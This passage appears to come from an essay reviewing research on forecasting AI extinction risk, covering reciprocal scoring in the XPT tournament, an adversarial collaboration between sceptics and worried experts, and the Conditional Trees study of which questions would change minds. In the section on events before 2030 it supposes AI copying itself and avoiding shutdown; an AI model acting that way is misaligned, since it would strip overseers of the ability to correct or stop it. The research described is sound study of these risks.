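Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the XPT began that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The organisers could calculate these scores immediately.

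The method assumes that careful people tend to get close to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth yourself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked about as well as normal scoring in some settings, such as estimating the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for estimates of AI extinction risk, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the answer.

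In both XPT groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was about 0.09 percent, so someone who trusts the method would give an estimate below 0.38 percent. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. The superforecasters' advantage may reflect only that they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

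Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. This was a mistake about other people's opinions rather than about the risk itself. If the group's estimates of the risk were ten times too high, a participant who predicted them exactly would get a perfect score, while one who knew the true risk and assumed that others did too would score badly. Future tournaments have a further problem because participants can now look up the published medians and repeat them.

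### Looking for questions that would change minds

The two camps mostly make similar predictions about the next few years, so events in that period can do little to show which camp is more reliable. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed significantly more about near-term developments in AI than about its risks.

One exception is the XPT's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to 1. But either answer would be evidence about the arrival of advanced AI, which accounts for only a small part of the disagreement over extinction.

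In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI, to try to find better questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

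Expectations about the pace of progress don't explain the disagreement either. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. If the sceptics had been certain of it, their 0.12 percent estimate of extinction risk would have risen only to about 0.13 percent, assuming that all of the risk comes from such AI. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. Their views on the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery.

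The institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the others started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are base rates of a kind, and we can't use any forecasting score to determine which one applies to AI.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. A strong candidate was a finding, by the AI-testing organisation METR or a similar group, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the answer to even one of the best questions would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants.

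Such small figures are partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average, so a large rise after an unlikely event has to go with a slight fall if it doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of some alarming incident that would raise the estimate to 5 percent. Without the incident, the estimate must fall to 0.56 percent, because

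0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1.

Learning whether the incident happens improves the expected logarithmic score about 9 percent as much as learning whether extinction happens. This makes the question about the incident very informative by the standards of this research.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for such questions more systematically. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of AI extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers linked the most informative events into trees of conditional probabilities.

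The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was worth on average 6.3 percent as much as knowing the final answer. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms was worth 0.28 percent as much. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. This result was statistically significant, but the sample was only eight people, who made quick judgements about small conditional probabilities, which is difficult even for superforecasters.

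McCaslin and colleagues measured what would change these people's minds, which may differ from what should change them. A superforecaster who would multiply their estimate by ten after an AI disaster might be overreacting, or their original estimate might have been far too low. The experts would learn most from whether researchers had managed to align AI with human intentions, while the superforecasters put more weight on concrete harm. When the first of these questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would.
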